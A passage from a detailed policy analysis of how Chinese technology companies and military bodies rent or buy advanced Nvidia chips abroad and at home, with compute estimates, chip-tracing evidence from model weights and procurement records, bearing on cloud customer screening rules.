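If the targets don't rent, better identity checks won't catch them, and governments should watch chip sales and data centres instead. The elimination argument is mostly an argument that they don't rent. The 2024 comments are nearly all about concealment, which presupposes that the targets want to rent. SIIA's prediction that hostile customers would move to foreign providers has the same premise. A sceptic can consistently believe that armies own their chips and that companies rent under false names, but not that the same actor owns all the chips it uses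 and also rents under a false name.

Doubts about identification also apply to measures other than reporting rules. In *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, supporters of the Remote Access Security Act call a strong identity scheme the starting point for complying with restrictions on cloud access. If front companies can defeat that scheme, they can also get around a licence requirement or a ban, so anyone who rejects screening on this ground should expect little from those measures either.

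WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote its November rule. The law firm takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue the rule. The bureau had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was outside its export regulations, and it had lobbied for a new statute. Its reluctance to issue the rule may therefore have been about legal authority, so it is not good evidence that officials thought Chinese companies didn't rent.

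One argument for letting the targets rent is commercial. Some of NSTAC's briefers feared that identity checks would send customers to Alibaba and Huawei, especially in emerging markets. Another argument is that renting keeps hostile customers where American agencies can watch them. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition adds that a cloud server is less risky than a hacker's own computer, because the provider controls the server and can detect and prevent abuse. Egan and Heim prefer rental to sale for much the same reason, but only with screening.

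## Chinese companies and the chips they rent abroad

Newspaper reports and one White House statement, all since November 2025, name five Chinese technology companies that have apparently rented advanced chips outside China. They did so because American rules, until November 2026, barred them from buying Nvidia's best chips but not from renting them abroad. The claim that rivals own their machines and so never appear among a cloud company's customers is therefore wrong for Chinese technology companies. It is far less certain how much of the rented compute goes into frontier training.

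Whether the five companies count as target actors depends on the policy. They are commercial developers, not the military organisations and Entity List companies that most worried Egan and Heim. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still only considering whether to put one of them, Moonshot AI, on a trade blacklist, according to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. But the November 2026 rule applies to any company headquartered in China, so all five are targets of current US policy.

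### The reported rentals

In November 2025 the Financial Times, citing two people with direct knowledge of the matter, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia. The article, syndicated as The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, describes a steady increase in offshore training after April 2025, when the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The companies typically leased data centres owned and operated by non-Chinese firms. Neither company commented, and the article gives no chip counts. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal figure of 36,000 Blackwell chips installed in Malaysia for ByteDance's use. Blackwell is the Nvidia generation after Hopper,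 which includes the H100.

The best-documented supply chain leads to INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. The Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips, in 32 server racks, from Nvidia to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker, which sold them for about $100 million to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. The chips stayed in Indonesia, and INF Tech used them over a network. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia chips reached China* repeats this account under a misleading headline. Indosat reportedly bought the racks only after securing INF Tech as a customer. Lawyers considered the arrangement legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*.

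Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, took a larger contract in Japan, with the Japanese data centre operator Datasection as the provider. Tan (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment article *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, says the contract covers 15,000 B200 chips, a Blackwell model, and is worth $1.2 billion. Datasection's filing left out the customer's name, but the Financial Times identified Tencent in December 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, the filing gives a price of $3.09 per chip-hour for three years. At that price, 15,000 chips would cost $1.22 billion, which agrees with Tan's figure. Tom's Hardware mentions locations in Japan and Australia, while Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026) mentions only a data centre near Osaka.

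Tencent's largest reported lease apparently lasted less than a year. On 30 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Tencent had agreed to rent about 100,000 advanced chips from Oracle, the American software and cloud company. The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (2026) gives the terms as five years and about $7 billion, with about 30 percent paid up front. The chips were in several Oracle data centres in Southeast Asia, and neither company identified the model. The price works out at $1.60 per chip-hour, which Tom's Hardware thought fitted a bulk order of Hopper chips better than one of Blackwells. Tencent planned to use the chips first to train larger versions of its Hunyuan models and then to run them, according to Exame's *Tencent aluga acesso a 100 mil chips da Oracle fora da China* (2026). It might later have offered the capacity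 to its own cloud customers.

On 4 November the Financial Times reported that Oracle had cancelled the lease after US officials raised concerns. Officials from Tencent's home province had also asked Tencent to support Chinese chips. Reuters could not immediately verify the cancellation, and had not been able to verify the lease either (*Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure*, Business Standard, 2026). If the reports are right, the US government stopped the largest known rental even though no rule forbade it. It could do so because the provider was American and someone had told a newspaper about the contract. Foreign providers such as Indosat and Datasection might have been harder to persuade.

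The Moonshot case has the least public evidence. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, posted that the start-up had acquired servers with GB300 chips, another Blackwell model, and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (quoted in *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Moonshot would own the servers it acquired, but the machines in Thailand may be rented or may belong to a subsidiary. Kratsios did not name a provider or give the number of chips in his post. A Chinese embassy spokesperson called the comments "entirely unfounded", AsiaOne reports. Moonshot did not respond.

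The last column of the table shows how much training each group of chips could do in 90 days if the whole group worked on a single job. The calculation assumes that a Blackwell chip can perform at most 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and that training achieves 40 percent of this.

| Customer | Place | Chips | Original source | Training compute in 90 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Southeast Asia | Not reported | Financial Times | Unknown |
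| ByteDance | Malaysia | 36,000 Blackwells | Wall Street Journal | 2.8 × 10^26 |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | Wall Street Journal | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Tencent, from Datasection | Japan, perhaps Australia | 15,000 Blackwells | Financial Times and a company filing | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Tencent, from Oracle (reported cancelled) | Southeast Asia | 100,000 of unknown type | Financial Times | 3.1 × 10^26, if H100s |
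| Moonshot | Thailand | Not reported | White House official | Unknown |

Three of these rentals were large enough for a training run above 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order. The figures for Tencent are upper limits because its chips were at more than one site, and a training run needs fast connections between chips.

Dozens of articles describe these cases, but nearly all repeat the two newspapers or Kratsios's post. The newspapers relied heavily on unnamed sources. Datasection's filing independently supports one contract. Tencent also came close to confirming the practice in November 2026, when it said that its "computing procurement, leasing and operations" complied with the law, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity as spy scandal* (2026). The companies and providers had little legal reason to hide these contracts,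 and none of the coverage includes a provider denying that it rents to Chinese customers. The rentals themselves are therefore well established, but the chip counts are less certain.

### What 2,300 Blackwell chips can train

Tan reports an argument that single rentals may be too small to matter. INF Tech's 2,300 chips, on this view, were enough to fine-tune frontier models but "orders of magnitude fewer" than it would need to train new ones. Under the same assumptions as in the table, the cluster delivers

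2,300 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

Dividing the size of a training run by this rate gives the time it would take.

| Training run (FLOP) | Time on INF Tech's cluster | Blackwells needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 50 days | 1,300 |
| 2 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 101 days | 2,600 |
| 10^26 | 1.4 years | 12,900 |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 6.9 years | 64,300 |

The argument is right about the largest models. Nobody would spend almost seven years on a training run of Grok 4's size, because the model would be long out of date by the time it was finished. Blackwell chips do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, so a developer who trained mostly in 8-bit might halve the time, but three and a half years is still far too long.

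"Orders of magnitude" is an exaggeration, though. INF Tech would need 28 times as many chips to match Grok 4's training compute in 90 days, and fewer than six times as many to reach 10^26 FLOP. Besides fine-tuning, its cluster could train a new model with as much compute as GPT-4, the most capable model in the world in early 2023, in a little over three months. A run of 10^25 FLOP would use about 2.8 million chip-hours and, at Datasection's price, cost less than $9 million. But INF Tech builds models for finance and health and may have no use for a frontier run, in which case it rents frontier-scale compute without needing it.

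The objection does not apply to the larger rentals. ByteDance's 36,000 chips in Malaysia would reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 160 days if they form one cluster. Tan's figure for a single start-up is therefore weak evidence about the companies that rent the most.

### Traces of Blackwell chips in published models

Open-weight models offer another kind of evidence, because some of their parameters preserve a trace of the chip that first generated them. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published an analysis of such traces through his research group, Unemployment Labs. It covers six Chinese models released since April 2026: two from DeepSeek, two from Moonshot, and one each from MiniMax and Ant Group. DePue concluded that the developers had at least begun creating all six on Blackwell chips.

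A model's parameters, or weights, start out as random-looking numbers that a program generates from a starting number called the seed. The chip divides this work among its processing units, so the number of units determines where each value ends up. Kasanmascheff gives DePue's simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. If 48 workers share the job, the first fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but if there are 40, the same numbers go in positions 1, 41 and 81.

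Hopper chips have 132 units, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152 depending on the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained on banned chips*. Training changes most of a model's original weights but leaves a few unchanged, such as those attached to symbols that never occurred in the training data. DePue searched some six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that would reproduce the unchanged weights, then tested the matches on weights he had left out of the search.

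A physical Blackwell chip reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit, while an H100 reproduced none. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced the weights and the Blackwell did not. DePue tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a chip he rented himself, which reproduced all 13 surviving rows he tried. According to Financial Express, the method also correctly identified the hardware used for 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

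DePue found one alternative explanation, that a chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD can produce the same layout if someone switches off about half its units. He ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five models. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the result, but DePue did not name them, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips by mid-November.

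Even if the analysis is correct, it identifies only the chips that created the starting values. A developer could start a model on one machine and train it on another, although there would rarely be much reason to. DePue's report, as quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), says the evidence "supports, without proving" the inference that the models were trained on Blackwells. The analysis also does not show where the chips were. The United States does not allow sales of Blackwells to Chinese companies, so the developers probably rented them or obtained smuggled ones, and the weights look the same either way.

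The results only partly match the reported rentals. According to Soha, the newest models that DePue examined from Alibaba and Tencent still carry Hopper traces, although Tencent had rented thousands of Blackwells in Japan. DeepSeek reportedly trains its models in China, yet its latest ones carry Blackwell traces. Tencent may have used its Japanese chips for other work or for unpublished models, and the Hopper chips could be rented too. Moonshot's Kimi K3 matches the group of chips that includes the GB300. This makes it more likely that Kratsios of the White House was right about the hardware, but the claim about Thailand remains untested.

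DePue's group also used the size of each model and the amount of training data it would require to estimate how many chips the training runs needed. The group says it isn't confident in these numbers. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT, gives 4,500 chips for Kimi K3 and 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The five largest runs together would have needed about 12,000.

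These are small clusters by American standards. In 90 days, 4,500 Blackwells at the speed assumed earlier deliver about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If DePue's estimate is roughly right, Moonshot trained Kimi K3, which it advertised as approaching the performance of Anthropic's leading model Fable, with about a third of the 10^26 FLOP that would have triggered a report under Biden's order. INF Tech's cluster could have done the same run in six months. A screening threshold of 10^26 FLOP might therefore miss the kind of Chinese model that most worried the White House in 2026, even if its developer rented every chip under its own name.

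### Estimates of the total

The known contracts are an incomplete sample. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, notes that if cloud companies track their total rentals to Chinese customers, they don't publish the figure or, to her knowledge, share it with the US government. She estimates that these customers rent between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is the sum of reported rentals. For the upper figure, she started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted those that belong to companies outside the cloud business, those that went to China and those that serve American frontier laboratories. The remainder is all the compute available to rent, so the Chinese total would be that high only if Chinese customers rented all of it. King thinks the true figure is probably near the bottom of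 the range, if the reports are accurate.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated in November 2026 that remote access supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That is about as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The share rises to about a third for compute usable for training the most advanced models, because rented chips tend to be in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. For this measure, ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, so INF Tech's cluster would only just qualify.

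Much of the visible evidence for this estimate comes from a few data centres. Epoch AI tracks the capacity of individual data centres, and ChinaTalk used its records to identify sites whose tenants are probably Chinese. Sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Three data centres in Johor hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, and an Oracle site on Batam holds most of the rest. DayOne runs two of the Johor data centres and Bridge Data Centres runs the third.

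ChinaTalk had to infer who uses these buildings. DayOne earns 69 percent of its revenue from a customer it describes as a global technology company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. This is probably right, since Verdict's *Oracle to establish cloud services centre in Indonesia* (2025) also names ByteDance as DayOne's largest client, with Oracle second. ByteDance's share of the chips in the two buildings is less certain, because the revenue figure covers all of DayOne's business. If ChinaTalk is wrong about the tenant of even one Johor site, its national total could change substantially.

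Some of this may not strictly be chip rental, since tenants could have installed their own chips in leased halls. US rules were supposed to stop Chinese companies from buying such chips through foreign subsidiaries, so the chips should legally belong to someone else. But a record of a building's size and main tenant does not show who bought the servers.

ChinaTalk's earlier estimate was quite different. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) added up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and estimated use of Western clouds. The total was about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, more than a third of it from remote access. King cites a figure of about 1 million for the rented part.

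The estimate of compute rented by Chinese companies rose from about 1 million to about 1.2 million, even as its share of the total fell from over a third to a fifth. Those figures imply a total of about 6 million in November, more than twice the April total. ChinaTalk describes the November model as new, so much of the increase may reflect a change of method, and the two estimates shouldn't be read as a trend.

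In a second April article, ChinaTalk checked the total by estimating how much compute China's AI services would need, and arrived at 2.8 million, almost exactly the same number. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the second author had seen his colleague's result and admitted to a good deal of guesswork, and ChinaTalk's new model in November implied a total twice as high. ChinaTalk calls its November numbers "illustrative, not gospel". They support the claim that rented compute is a substantial part of the Chinese total, probably between a tenth and a half, but they are too rough to support a much more exact estimate.

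These estimates provide little information about chips in the United States. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably rent chips there too, but that they prefer other countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily at home. If he is right, rentals in the United States are either few or unusually well hidden.

### How much of the rented compute trains frontier models

Some of the rented chips are not used for training. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Chinese companies also use their Southeast Asian data centres to serve customers outside China. ByteDance's main business is a video service, which needs a great deal of computing to choose what each viewer sees next. The November 2026 rule exempts chips used only for commercial recommendation systems, and ChinaTalk has raised the concern that DayOne's largest customer could claim this exemption for much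 of its capacity. No public source shows how much of the computing goes to training, serving and recommendations.

The pool is large enough that the split between training and other uses may not matter much. A run of Grok 4's size would occupy about 162,500 H100s for 90 days, which is under 14 percent of 1.2 million. Even if 85 percent of the rented chips served users or ranked videos, the rest could complete such a run every three months, provided enough of them were in one place. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need less than 3 percent of the pool. Training also had priority in at least one contract, since Tencent planned to train Hunyuan models on Oracle's chips before running anything else on them.

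In April ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use remote chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader replied that the distance between an engineer in China and a data centre abroad is hardly an obstacle. The reader seems to be right, because the chips that constantly exchange data during training are all in the same building, and the engineers mostly need to start the job, watch its progress and collect the result. Chinese restrictions on exporting private data are a more serious problem. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that a company customising a model on a Chinese client's data has to do that training in China.

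DeepSeek is the best example for the sceptics. According to The Irish Times, people with knowledge of the matter said in 2025 that it trained its models in China, on Nvidia chips it had acquired before the export bans. Later reports give a different account of the chips but also place them in China. In December 2025 The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwells. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) says the chips were allegedly first installed in data centres in countries that allowed their sale, passed inspection there, and were then sent to China in pieces. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* reports that a US official told Reuters the chips are in Inner Mongolia, a region of China.

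If this is true, the Blackwell traces in DeepSeek's models come from smuggled chips, and no cloud company's customer list would have shown their use. Smuggling is extensive enough to make this explanation credible. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report of more than $1 billion in smuggled chips over about three months, and a US indictment that accuses employees of the server maker Super Micro, who have not been convicted, of diverting $2.5 billion worth. Chinese-made chips are a less likely explanation for most of the leading models. Epoch AI's best guess, in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026), is that Chinese laboratories often run models on these chips but rarely use them for the first and largest stage of training.

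Several Chinese laboratories may also need less training compute than their results suggest. Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, saves some of the work of discovering good answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fake accounts. Kratsios later said that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop Kimi K3. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, reports that some experts doubted distilling Fable could be the main source of Kimi K3's abilities, because the two models were released so close together.

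Distillation probably did not replace most of the training. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. Even if each contained 10,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, the total would be 34 billion tokens, while developers normally use many trillions in the first stage of training. The exchanges could still have been valuable in later stages, where a model learns to write code or use tools from a relatively small number of good examples. According to a State Department cable from April 2026, distilled models look comparable to the original on selected tests but do not match its full performance. If so, a company that wants an equal model still needs a large cluster. Any company with many users also needs chips to run its model.

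### What the companies did when they expected restrictions

In early November 2026, Nvidia told its cloud customers to sell at least 51 percent of their capacity to non-Chinese companies, according to Infobae, which cites the Financial Times. Such a limit would have little purpose unless some providers were already selling about half or more of their capacity to Chinese companies.

About a week later, three unnamed people told Reuters that Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve chips abroad. The three expected tighter rules because of a scandal over contacts between Nvidia's chief executive and an alleged Chinese agent. According to Khaleej Times, a major Chinese cloud company had discussed whether to lock in foreign capacity, some companies had approached data centre operators, and smaller laboratories were considering the same. Companies with enough chips in China would have had less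 reason to hurry. The report describes discussions and enquiries but no signed contracts.

The largest of these companies would apparently rather own chips than rent them. According to ChinaTalk, the US House of Representatives disclosed that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s, an improved version of the H100, for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security returned the applications without acting on them. Approval would have given the two companies nearly as much compute of their own as ChinaTalk thinks all Chinese companies rent, and they would have had much less need to rent and so appear in cloud providers' records.

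## Rival governments and militaries with their own clusters

A defence ministry can order chip manufacturers to serve it first, so it has even less reason than ByteDance or Alibaba to rely on chips that a foreign company controls. Sceptics of screening therefore expect that rival states will never rent from cloud companies.

Nearly all the evidence comes from China, and it mostly supports that expectation. Chinese state bodies and the Chinese military do rent compute, but their known contracts are far too small for a frontier training run, and the direct supplier is almost always a Chinese company.

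### Why a military might avoid a foreign cloud, or use one

The most obvious risk of renting from a foreign provider is surveillance. Tan points out that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, but they are technically able to. A foreign provider can also end the contract. Oracle reportedly cancelled Tencent's lease about five weeks after the lease became public. A military that depended on such a lease could lose its compute at the start of a crisis.

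Some military work can't run on a distant server. Tan gives autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions as examples. A military also would not want to copy classified data onto somebody else's machines.

Secrecy is less of an obstacle to the largest training runs, however. The first and most expensive stage of training a language model uses mostly public text. Classified material would normally come in later, during fine-tuning, which takes far fewer chips. A military could therefore let a company do the large run wherever the company liked, then do the classified fine-tuning on military machines.

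Chinese policy also favours domestic hardware. Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025) reports, citing two sources, that guidance requires new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Regulators told projects less than 30 percent complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them.

The main reasons to rent anyway are shortage and cost. A military university's engineering department has to work within a budget and doesn't control the national chip supply. Its project may not be secret, and a supplier can rent it a few Nvidia servers by the month. Buying through a university or a small reseller also makes the military connection harder to see.

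### What the eleven entities asked for

The best-known evidence that Chinese state bodies use foreign clouds is a review from August 2024. For Reuters' *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, reporters read more than 50 tender documents from public Chinese databases. At least 11 state-linked entities had sought restricted American technology or cloud services in the previous year. Reuters also published a list of them:

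| Entity | What it sought | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), Suzhou institute | Servers with Nvidia A100s | 4,000 chips |
| Tsinghua University | Servers with A100s | At least 80 chips, for almost 500,000 yuan |
| China Coal Research Institute | Servers with A100s | 4 servers |
| Southern University of Science and Technology | Server with A100s | 8 chips for four months, for 196,000 yuan |
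| China National Knowledge Infrastructure | Cloud account with A100s | Three years |
| Shenzhen University | Amazon account with A100s and H100s | 200,000 yuan |
| Zhejiang Lab | Amazon computing for a language model | 184,000 yuan |
| Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College | Amazon account with A100s | 85,000 yuan |
| National Center of Technology Innovation for EDA | Amazon account to use Claude 3 | 600,000 yuan |
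| Sichuan University | OpenAI models through Microsoft | 40 million tokens |
| Changan Automobile | OpenAI models through Microsoft | Not reported |

None of the eleven is a military unit, and the last three wanted to use finished models rather than train their own. At the exchange rate Reuters used, 200,000 yuan is about $28,000. Zhejiang Lab told Reuters it had not gone through with its purchase.

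Only the USTC institute asked for a large cluster. The A100, which Nvidia introduced before the H100, performs at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, 4,000 of them deliver

4,000 × 312 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP

in 90 days. That is about a fifth of the compute behind GPT-4, which was already a year old at the time of the tender. A run of 10^26 FLOP would have taken more than six years. The institute did not specify a purpose. A company in the Chinese city of Hefei fulfilled the tender, and Reuters could not determine whose cloud it used, so even this rental may have been entirely Chinese.

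The Fujian college's tender was worth only 85,000 yuan, about $12,000, although the supplier offered access to clusters of more than 4,000 A100s. At $2 per chip-hour, that sum would pay for 4,000 chips for an hour and a half. Amazon said that most of the money was for skills training and that the small cloud portion used no restricted chips.

All four entities that named Amazon went through Chinese intermediaries, so Amazon's direct customer was a reseller. Tan describes all eleven as seeking access in third countries, but Reuters did not report where the servers were. The review shows that state-linked bodies were willing to use American clouds, but it gives no example of one renting frontier-scale compute from them.

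### What the Chinese military asks for

Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) analysed thousands of AI-related procurement documents from the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), they report that most of the relevant requests were for chips to install on the military's own premises. In May 2025, for instance, a PLA laboratory requested 16 H100s for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling.

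Several documents were instead requests for cloud computing. In July 2024 a PLA unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could provide A100s or the older V100s. A core is a small part of an ordinary processor, so a core-hour provides much less computation than a chip-hour. Even 10 million hours on whole A100s would yield 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the compute used to train GPT-4.

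*PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the data company WireScreen, examines 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025, more than 540 of which name a specific chip model. It also describes a 20-million-yuan agreement between the PLA's logistics force and Paratera, a Chinese company that sells computing time. The military sends its jobs over a network to chips in a Chinese data centre. One supplier charged 10 yuan per hour for an H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At that price, the agreement would cover 2 million chip-hours, or about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

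The largest contract WireScreen found was a purchase by the National University of Defense Technology, which awarded 396 million yuan, about $55 million, for a cluster of 474 servers. At prices that two Chinese universities paid in 2026, that sum would buy about 1,500 H100s or 4,600 A100s. Either set could perform a little under 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. The actual cluster could probably do less, since the money also had to pay for the rest of the hardware.

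Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an both buys and rents AI chips. It researches military aircraft and missiles and has been on the US Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 it bought two H200s for its management school for 874,700 yuan, about $123,000, according to Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. Earlier in the year it had signed five rental contracts with Chinese suppliers. Two of these each gave its cybersecurity school eight H200s for seven months at about 441,000 yuan, roughly what the university paid for one H200.

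Those 16 rented chips could perform about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP in seven months, roughly a thousandth of 10^26. The school used them for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The records give little information about where the suppliers got the chips or where the servers were.

Other purchases were similarly small. Beihang University, which also does military research, bought four A800s in April 2026. Reuters' *Explained* (2025) describes a tender from Beihang's cybersecurity school to rent H200-level computing power. The PLA Air Force Medical University sought eight H200s. According to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), a research institute under China's industry ministry awarded a contract for four A100s. Tsinghua, which planned to rent at least 80 A100s, had already bought about 80 after the 2022 export ban, as Tom's Hardware's *Despite sanctions,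 Chinese military, universities, and government bodies procure Nvidia GPUs* reports.

Nvidia has stressed how small these numbers are. In *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (The New York Times, 2026), a company spokesman said that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more and called the idea that the Chinese military relied on a few Nvidia chips "silly". Neither side is neutral, since Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and WireScreen sells data about Chinese companies. WireScreen's evidence suggests that military units want American chips and that suppliers agree to provide them, though the records don't confirm delivery. This is compatible with Nvidia's claim that the units don't depend on those chips for frontier-scale work.

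Public tenders are also a biased sample. A secret frontier project probably wouldn't advertise for suppliers, so the military could have a large contract even though the published ones are small. A front company like Corvane Labs would be missing from these databases too.

### The clusters and chips China has at home

If ChinaTalk's November 2026 estimate is roughly right, about four-fifths of China's AI compute is not rented from abroad. Much of it belongs to companies, but state bodies finance or share in many projects. By mid-2024, China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the think tank SCSP, found that at least 88 of 856 organisations involved in this construction had ties to the PLA, the defence industry or bodies under US sanctions. The 88 could include both an army laboratory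 and a supplier with one defence contract, so a tie doesn't mean that the military controls a data centre's chips.

Some of the clusters are large enough to matter for compute oversight. In July 2026 the server maker Sugon exhibited the Dawning 8000, which China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) calls China's first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 AI processors. China Daily is a state newspaper, and processor count alone doesn't determine how quickly a cluster can train a model. Reuters found a plan for a computing hub in Xinjiang, in western China, with more than 8,000 H200s and 4,500 servers of Huawei chips. The H200s alone could perform about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, slightly more than training GPT-4 required, but a tender doesn't guarantee that anyone obtained them.

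Huawei is the main domestic source of AI chips. People with knowledge of its plans told the Wall Street Journal that it would ship about 1.5 million in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, according to UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese news report. About 750,000 of these would be from its newest series, the Ascend 950. Supply is still far below demand. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, the orders come largely from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and the shortage is partly due to the low share of usable chips that Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, gets from each silicon wafer. Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up, according to Peddie (2026), *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

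Even if the market is short of chips, a government that wanted a large military cluster could tell Huawei to fill its order before ByteDance's. According to UDN, Nvidia's best chip is about four times as powerful as Huawei's. If that Nvidia chip is a Blackwell, a Huawei chip can perform about 6 × 10^14 operations a second. At 40 percent efficiency, a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 51,000 Huawei chips, or 7 percent of the Ascend 950s planned for 2026. Huawei's chips may well be less efficient in training, but even at half that efficiency the run would need 14 percent.

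This calculation supports the sceptics more strongly than the procurement records do. It shows that the Chinese state could own enough compute for a 10^26 FLOP run, although no public document shows the PLA carrying one out. It also helps explain why individual laboratories keep looking for Nvidia chips. A laboratory that needs 16 chips probably can't demand priority from Huawei, and its researchers may already have software that works on Nvidia hardware. Taipei Times (2025) found the same mixture, with defence contractors advertising their use of Huawei chips while Nvidia hardware continued to appear.

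Commercial laboratories will find it harder than the army to rely on domestic chips. Epoch AI expects that Huawei's planned chips will not close the gap with Nvidia this decade, even if Huawei meets its own schedule. The companies that rent compute abroad will therefore probably still want to, whatever the army does.

### Whether a company's rental counts as the state's

Some American officials reject the distinction between commercial and military compute because of those companies. Beijing encourages the PLA to buy from civilian companies under a strategy called military-civil fusion. CSET counted 1,560 organisations that won at least one AI-related PLA contract in 2023 or 2024. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (October 2025) found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models.

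McFaul and Bresnick turn this into an argument for restricting companies' compute. To their knowledge, commercial laboratories, not the government, build China's most capable models. The PLA then adapts those models. One unit in Anhui province wanted to connect DeepSeek to a training ground for hackers, with functions including "intelligent attack". Another document described a system for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles. If a company trains a better model on rented chips and the PLA uses it, the military benefits from the rental without signing a contract. Supporters of restrictions can add that Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work.

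A military can benefit from a company's work without directing it. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish many of their models as open weights, so any army can download them without the developer's help. If that benefit made a developer part of the military, an American laboratory would become part of the Chinese military when a PLA unit downloaded its model. A company's legal duty to help the state also doesn't show that the state has used that company's foreign chips. None of the procurement reviews describes the PLA running a job on chips that a company had rented abroad.

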